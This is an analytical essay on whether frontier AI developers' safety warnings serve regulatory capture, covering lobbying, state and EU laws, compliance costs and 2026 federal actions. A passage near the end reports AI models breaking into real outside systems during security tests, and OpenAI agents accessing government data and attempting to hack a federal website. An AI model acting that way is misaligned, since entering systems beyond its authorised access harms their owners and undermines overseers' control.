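
Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The group's spokesman told CNBC that the money was only for educating the public about AI policy. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, according to Earle's New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). The two donations total about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Its employees can each donate up to $5,000 a year to a separate committee that gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

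The two sides fought most directly over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stricter act than the one New York adopted, CNBC reported. Earle described an opposing effort of $10 million by groups affiliated with Anthropic, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a committee backing Bores.

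Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act in its final form, so its campaign punished a legislator for a stricter version that the governor had already weakened. Other legislators will have noticed that a strict first draft can draw such a campaign. If that makes them more cautious, every frontier developer's regulatory exposure falls, including Anthropic's. Anthropic, however, funded the other side. A company that wanted only the light rules it already follows had little reason to help fund that fight, since New York had enacted such rules in December.

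Earle quoted a sceptic, the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." His argument is plausible for a rule that costs Anthropic less than its rivals. But the stricter RAISE Act would have raised the maximum fines tenfold for every developer it covered, so supporting it was an unlikely way to gain an advantage.

The groups also disagree less than their spending suggests. Both support some safeguards and protections for children. They differ mainly over whether federal law should override state laws, though Public First Action's leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that doing so would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach.

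It's hard to say how much the spending affected the results. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, while Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First Action to lose. But groups like these often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. In November, the publication Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" that the industry's groups had done poorly in the general election and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided many races.

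### What the companies wrote about the state bills

On SB 1047, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all put their views in writing. Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024 offered support if legislators amended the bill. It argued that the state should mostly punish companies after a catastrophe instead of prescribing precautions in advance, because the science of preventing one was still new. Senator Wiener accepted several of its requests:

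| What Anthropic requested | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | The division was gone |
| Narrower enforcement before any harm | Civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
| Published safety protocols | A duty to publish them, with redactions |
| The quality of a protocol to count when a court judges whether a developer took reasonable care | A clause to that effect |
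| No duty on operators of large computing clusters to check their customers | The duty remained |

These requests fit the capture theory fairly well. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a duty to publish one required little new work from it, and the changes to enforcement lowered the expected cost of the law for every developer. The rejected request fits less well, because checking customers mainly burdens companies that rent out computing power, and Anthropic rents it from others. Anthropic objected that the duty to check customers duplicated federal requirements.

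On 21 August, after the amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. The amended bill still contained the audits and the duty of care. A company that cared only about its own exposure would have secured its amendments and then opposed the bill, or at least kept quiet.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. He argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. Google sent a letter expressing concerns, and Meta argued that the bill would deter developers from releasing open models by holding them responsible for what other people did with them. Both companies opposed the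 bill on principle, but Meta's objection was more specific, because developers do lose control of open models.

The companies were friendlier to SB 53, which required less of them. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, days before the final vote, and suggested that later rules should require more detail about how developers test their models. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to work with the federal government's AI testing centre. Legislators adopted only a narrow version of this proposal, which lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal standard for reporting incidents. Meta called the signed law a positive step.

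Anthropic departed from its usual pattern on New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark wrote that the company had taken no position on the bill but worried that it was too broad and could expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Clark's complaint contradicts what Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts, because a company trying to burden small competitors would not object on their behalf. The argument was also convenient for Anthropic, a large company that faced the same fines. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed in December.

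### What they told the White House in 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. The new administration had made clear that it disliked regulation, so the submissions show what companies said about catastrophe to an unreceptive audience.

Anthropic's submission was the most alarming. It predicted that AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and it warned about biological and cyber weapons. It asked the government to build up its capacity to test American and foreign models for such dangers, tighten chip export controls and improve security at AI companies. It did not propose that the government license models or block their release, which Amodei would ask for in June 2026, and it did not request preemption.

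OpenAI presented its proposals as a way to stay ahead of China. Companies would work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. Less than two years earlier, Altman had suggested mandatory licences. Google also asked for preemption of state laws, and argued that developers should not be liable when others misuse their models. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", although Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. Meta concentrated on the benefits of open models and, like OpenAI and Google, on permission to train on copyrighted work.

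The final plan, published in July 2025, included something for each company. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, supported open models and called for testing frontier models for national security risks. The administration might have chosen these policies even without the companies' letters.

### Evidence in public comments

One theory holds that companies capture regulators by supplying so much technical information that nobody else can keep up. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory by studying comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. They included only cases where the agency later responded with a document, such as a report or guidance.

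The researchers started with 13,698 comments. They removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns. That left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to find every source cited in the comments and checked the model's accuracy against more than 100 comments they had annotated by hand. They then sorted the sources into research, law, government documents and websites.

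Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. That is about four sources from a business and nearly ten from a university in a comment of typical length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

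About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but that share did not differ reliably from other groups'. Across businesses, universities, trade associations and civil society, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a way to capture regulators with information. That is a fair reading of the counts, though a company doesn't need many citations if officials already treat it as the expert on its own models. The study did not record whether a comment asked for stricter or looser rules or mentioned catastrophe, and it did not measure whether comments influenced the result. It found that trade associations cite law and government documents at two to three times the rate of businesses.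 Companies may therefore leave much of the legal argument to associations, and a company's own letters may understate how hard it is fighting a rule.

Research on how much commenters influence other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

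### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the clearest known case of a company asking for less regulation in private than its chief executive seemed to want in public. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Commission over the AI Act. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that the law should not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, a category that carried heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. It wrote that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself but could have high-risk uses.

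When Time's article appeared, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. His calls can be reconciled with the paper, because OpenAI sent it about eight months before his Senate testimony, and a company can want licences for future models and lighter rules for GPT-3. However, the deflection theory also predicts that combination. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, then withdrew the threat within days.

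OpenAI got part of what it wanted, since the act does not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk. But European legislators added separate duties for these models, including risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful ones, so the final law covered OpenAI's models more directly than the Commission's original proposal had.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with those duties. Its safety and security chapter covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

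### Whether companies that warn more ask for stricter rules

| Company | Public warnings | SB 1047 | Action Plan, 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frequent and increasingly specific | Requested changes, then gave qualified support | Federal testing and tighter chip exports | Signed |
| OpenAI | Strong in 2023, weaker by 2025 | Opposed | Voluntary cooperation in return for preemption | Signed |
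| Google | Regular from Hassabis, few from Pichai | Opposed | Preemption and less liability for developers | Signed |
| Meta | Few, and LeCun dismissed the risk | Opposed | Open models and copyright | Refused |

Anthropic warns the most and also asks for the strictest rules. With only four companies this is weak evidence, because even if warnings and requests were unrelated, the company that warned most would also ask for the strictest rules one time in four. Among the other three companies, the pattern mostly disappears. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 just as Meta did, and they were the ones who asked the White House for preemption. They were more favorable to regulation than Meta only in signing the EU code, and the duties underlying it were already law. Amazon, which has no comparable record of warnings, also signed it.

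Musk is stronger evidence of a link. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, publicly supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI, and accepted the part of the EU code that deals with catastrophe while rejecting the rest. xAI was also behind its rivals in 2024, so a law that slowed everyone might have helped it catch up.

Changes within a company are more informative, because its business and leaders stay roughly the same. OpenAI asked for less regulation as Altman warned less, which fits a link between warnings and requests. Anthropic fits only in part. Amodei was warning of biological weapons in 2023, but the company asked for little more than transparency and federal testing until June 2026, and the draft bill it then gave to congressional offices was weaker than its public proposals. Both companies also asked for less in 2025, when the administration was hostile to regulation,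 than when politicians had seemed open to it. Their requests tracked what politicians would accept at least as closely as what the companies said about the danger.

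## Who carries the cost of the rules that passed

Frontier AI laws would favour incumbents if small developers had to pay for them, because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. David Sacks objected to audits for this reason. In the United States, small developers mostly don't have to pay, because California and New York reserve their expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois built its law on the same template. The European Union has no such exemption, and even in the United States, customers can pass some costs on to exempt companies.

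### Who has to comply

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. It must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a developer above the threshold must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from its internal use of models.

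New York's legislature first defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on training compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The 2026 amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models have no duties under the amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and pay a share of the operating costs of its oversight office.

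The European Union applies its heaviest duties at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American compute threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine.

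The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | California | New York | European Union | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the heaviest duties | Over 10^26 |
| Size test for heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue last year | $500 million or more in revenue last year | None | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
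| Main duties above that line | Safety framework and risk summaries | The same, plus registration and fees | Risk assessments, security and incident reports | Safety framework, annual audit, registration and fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order on a model; $1 million per violation per day for breaching the main duties |

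The FRONTIER Act also has a top tier, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain a licensed outside verifier, who would report to the government at least every six months. The bill's burden therefore grows with company size, the opposite of what a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

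The federal size test would cover some companies that the state test does not. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little counts as small under California's law, which considers only revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could need an annual audit, and a penalty of $1 million a day could soon exceed its sales. Such a company is unlikely to be poor, though, because the federal test would cover it only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI.

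### A fixed cost of $10 million

Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, and compare what happens with and without an exemption for companies under $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $100 million | 10% | Nothing |

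Without the exemption, compliance takes a hundred times as large a share of revenue from the $100 million company as from the $10 billion company. With the exemption, the smaller company has a slight cost advantage, though it still has to pay for a short transparency report and a way of reporting incidents.

The exemption can also discourage a company from growing. If a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, growing from $490 million to $510 million in sales earns it $4 million but adds $10 million in compliance costs. It has to grow past $540 million to be better off than it was at $490 million. A company might delay growth for that reason, or sell itself to a larger one that already complies. But a company whose sales double every year would go from $490 million to $540 million in less than two months, so the disincentive is probably small for a successful AI developer.

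Legislators can also change which developers the rules cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by contrast, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Europe's rules are more likely to favour incumbents. A company with €100 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google. Its maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of its revenue, while the maximum for a company with €10 billion in revenue is 3%. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged the most intensive requirements in a draft of the EU code "(mostly) feasible for big companies", but smaller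 developers have fewer people to do the work.

### What compliance might cost

Most published estimates of the paperwork's cost are far below the $10 million in the example. But all of them are forecasts, and most come from people who support or oppose the rules.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used language models to estimate the cost of an earlier, stricter version of New York's bill. The estimates in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) range from 1,070 to 2,810 staff hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The institute published the work without naming a separate funder. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in an earlier Rinehart article, the highest estimate comes to about $283,000. Rinehart opposed the bill and so had little reason to underestimate its cost. But a language model's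 guess is weak evidence, and staff hours leave out auditors' fees and delayed releases.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed rule requiring quarterly reports on powerful models and computing clusters would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The department described these companies as "well-resourced technology companies", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. Trade groups said the department's estimate was much too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, also cites a cryptocurrency executive who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in annual revenue.

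The Future Society, a non-profit, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (December 2023) that complying with the European Parliament's demanding draft would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. It published the memo to argue for stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to find the cost negligible.

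The most alarming analysis, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industry to shut down or leave the state, but it gives no figure for compliance costs. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, publicised this conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Encina did not state who paid for the analysis, but the chamber's foundation hosts it online.

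Encina's figures mostly describe the size of California's AI industry, not how the bill would change it. They include 111,259 workers in a category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%, and the chamber repeated the mistake. Encina supported its claim that start-ups couldn't rely on the bill's $100 million threshold by citing Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. The analysis is useful as a record of the opponents' case but contains almost no information about what a developer would have paid.

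The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would give the largest companies an unfair advantage over start-ups and open-source developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which is some evidence against this.

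Government fees may cost large developers more than the paperwork does. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a ballot measure's proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of that. If six developers split $30 million equally, each would pay $5 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay the most and gain no advantage.

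A delayed release can cost more than all of these, and the cost rises with a company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the suspension lasted the full 45 days, a company that earned half its revenue from that model would lose about 6% of a year's revenue, which is $616 million on revenue of $10 billion and $6.2 million on revenue of $100 million. A small company is more likely to depend on a single model, so it could lose a larger share.

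### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence that technology rules can favour large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors.

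Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on small developers in "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

These results don't transfer directly to frontier AI, because the GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles EU residents' personal data. A two-person app company has to comply, and firms with fewer than 250 employees get only modest relief. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only companies that train models at enormous expense, and exempt most of the lower-revenue ones from the main duties. An app maker that buys access to Claude or GPT has no duties under either law.

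A start-up that buys access to a developer's models may still pay a little more for it. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passed the whole $10 million cost on to its customers, its prices would rise by 0.1%, and a start-up that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay an extra $1,000 a year.

In the vendor study, small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, regardless of the vendors' own compliance costs. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or hospital buys only from developers with a published safety framework and an outside audit. In *What California's New AI Safety Law Means for Developers*, Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab expected companies below the thresholds to face this kind of pressure from investors, customers and supply contracts. In the $10 million example, an exempt company whose customers all insisted on full compliance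 would again pay 10% of its revenue.

That is the most plausible way for the American laws to favour incumbents, but there is little evidence yet of how often it happens. The pressure would fall mainly on start-ups that train their own models, because those that build on a large developer's model can often show customers that developer's documents.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

Advocates of open models had reason to worry about SB 1047, but SB 53 is much easier on them. It has no shutdown requirement, and its security provision covers only unreleased weights. It also settles Andreessen Horowitz's question of whether a start-up that modifies someone else's model has to count the cost of the original. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and adapts it with little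 computing power is not covered, which leaves Sacks's "long tail of small custom models" outside the law.

New York came closer to covering small models. The act Hochul signed in December 2025 covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended definition covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The change helped small developers but also excluded models that might copy many of a frontier model's abilities.

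Developers who release model weights can still face regulatory duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a substantial modification and require a new risk assessment. In Europe, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency duties unless their model is classified as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing powerful models trained with less computation.

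Omaar's second point matters more for competition with foreign developers. A company in China that matches an American model with a tenth of the computation may fall below the American threshold. If it gives its weights away, its revenue may stay below $500 million even if its models are popular. New York's law applies to foreign developers that make their models available in the state, but New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office. American frontier developers are therefore at a disadvantage compared with such companies, although the paperwork estimates suggest that the disadvantage is small under the current laws.

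American companies that sell in Europe also have to follow European rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a multinational company will sometimes find it cheaper to offer its EU-compliant product everywhere than to maintain two versions. A developer that already prepares risk assessments for the EU can reuse much of that work to comply with the California and New York laws, so those laws cost it less than they would cost a rival that sells only in the United States.

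### Companies that already follow the rule

$10 million a year is too little to decide which frontier developer wins, but the companies differ in how much they have to change. Sen. Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". According to SB 53's findings, major developers already publish safety frameworks, but not all of them report enough.

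Audits are a good test of who carries the cost, because companies differed in whether they had committed to them before Illinois required them. In 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* also lists Anthropic among the groups whose concerns led legislators to clarify who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information.

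Suppose one developer voluntarily spends $8 million a year on outside reviews and its rival spends nothing. If a law then requires both to buy a $10 million audit, the first developer's costs rise by $2 million and the rival's by $10 million. The law lowers the first developer's relative exposure, but only by removing the $8 million disadvantage that developer had chosen to accept.

When safety rules also bind its rivals, a company that wants to keep its safety practices no longer has to worry about a rival saving money by skipping them. Alex Bores defended the RAISE Act on this basis, saying it would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". But the company can no longer drop its audit when money is short, or use the audit to stand out to customers and recruits once everyone has one. Under SB 53, a large developer that weakens its safety framework must publish a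 justification within 30 days, and one that ignores its framework risks a fine.

A rule that slowed development could shift far more money between frontier developers than an audit does. Amodei proposed a speed limit of this kind in November, but no state has passed one.

Companies that already comply may gain more from federal preemption than from any burden the rules place on competitors. In a June 2026 blueprint, a frontier developer proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer ready to follow all three laws would have little new to do and, like its frontier rivals, would be protected from stricter state laws.

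## How the White House, agencies and courts treated companies that warned

A statute applies to every developer above its threshold, but a president or an agency can single out one company. In 2026 the Trump administration singled out Anthropic, the developer that warns most. But it responded to the year's most alarming disclosures, from Anthropic and OpenAI, with two voluntary measures.

### Mythos and the June executive order

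Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the clearest case of a disclosure that prompted federal action. The administration was already working on AI and cybersecurity policy, and Mythos prompted it to speed up, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work and met Amodei that month to discuss the model, among other things. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* also attributes the resulting order to officials' concern about models such as Mythos. These are journalists' accounts of officials' thinking, and the order itself refers more vaguely to "new national security considerations" that advanced AI introduces.

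Trump signed the order on 2 June, after scrapping a stricter version. The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model before its release, and the final order asks for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) says the draft was dropped after industry complained of overregulation. Trump said he scrapped it because it could have hurt American competitiveness.

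David Sacks, by then advising from outside the White House, helped weaken the order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks obtained the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He and an economic official also pushed for a sentence that rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

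The order's remaining provisions bind federal agencies, not developers. Agencies had 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which developers consult the government before a release, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), who call the order "light-touch". Under the order, the attorney general must also give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which poses little threat to developers.

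The order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find and patch software flaws together. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compared it to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's existing programme for giving a small group early access to Mythos. The resemblance seems to be weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the clearinghouse is voluntary and puts no burden on Anthropic's competitors.

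The Mythos disclosure therefore raised the chance of federal action, and complaints from industry then removed most of the burden. Anthropic did not publicly ask for the weaker version. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Axios reported, Amodei wrote that it should go further and make testing mandatory.

### The September accord and its deadlines

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, other AI developers made similar admissions. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (2026) described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems, according to CNN and The Indian Express. In September, the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission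 and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four levels of checks at companies, including outside evaluators and an independent board to supervise safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but proposes none.

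The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

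The table sets these measures beside two that federal officials imposed on Anthropic in the same year:

| Measure | Date | Effect on developers | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label | February–March 2026 | Restricts the use of Claude in Pentagon work, including by contractors | Yes |
| Executive order | 2 June 2026 | Invites developers to give 30 days' access before release | Only on agencies |
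| Export restrictions on two Claude models | June 2026, later lifted | Anthropic switched both models off for all customers | Yes |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Accord deadlines | Agreed 3 December 2026 | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December | No |

Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures. Amodei's essay calling for embedded evaluators appeared about two weeks before the signing, and Amodei later said that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The essay may have influenced the wording. But the government's own websites had become targets, which gave it reason enough to want some kind of agreement even without the essay.

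The incidents and the essay did not move the administration very far. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", but two months later he attacked Amodei's plan for mandatory audits as a burden that only big companies could absorb. He evidently objected to making the audits mandatory as much as to the audits themselves.

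### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Both binding measures in the table applied only to Anthropic, so it matters whether its warnings caused them. The early history suggests that warnings alone did not. Amodei had been warning Congress about biological weapons since 2023, yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The next month, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the Washington Examiner.

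The public quarrel began in October 2025, when Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay warning about AI, which he described as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture, and blamed it for state regulation. He also accused it of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". He was therefore objecting to the company's warnings, its support for regulation and its perceived politics at once. No agency took action against Anthropic at that point.

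The serious damage to Anthropic came in February and March 2026, from a dispute over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Defence contractors then had to verify that they did not use Anthropic's models in government work, according to CPO Magazine.

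The government's stated reason for punishing Anthropic was the company's limits on the use of its models, and most of the evidence supports that. Two facts suggest there were other reasons too. Trump's order covered every agency, including many that have nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. OpenAI also announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, and said that it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance. If the government accepted a similar limit from OpenAI, its existing hostility to Anthropic, or the way Anthropic had argued its case in public, probably made the punishment worse.

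Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. The rulings point in different directions:

- In August, a federal district court in San Francisco largely sided with Anthropic. It ruled that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated the company's First Amendment rights, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
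- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

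Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The August ruling comes closest to a judicial finding that the government punished a company for its speech. But the lawsuit arose from a dispute over surveillance and weapons, so the speech was probably Anthropic's stand on military use, not its warnings about extinction. The two are related, since a company that fears losing control of AI has an obvious reason not to let it fire weapons unsupervised.

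The Mythos announcement seems to have improved relations for a while, perhaps because disclosing that a model is dangerous also shows the government that it is useful. Two months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Wiles was meeting Amodei, and officials were pushing to give agencies wider access to Mythos to test their own networks.

In June 2026 the government reversed course again when the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, gives no reason for the decision.

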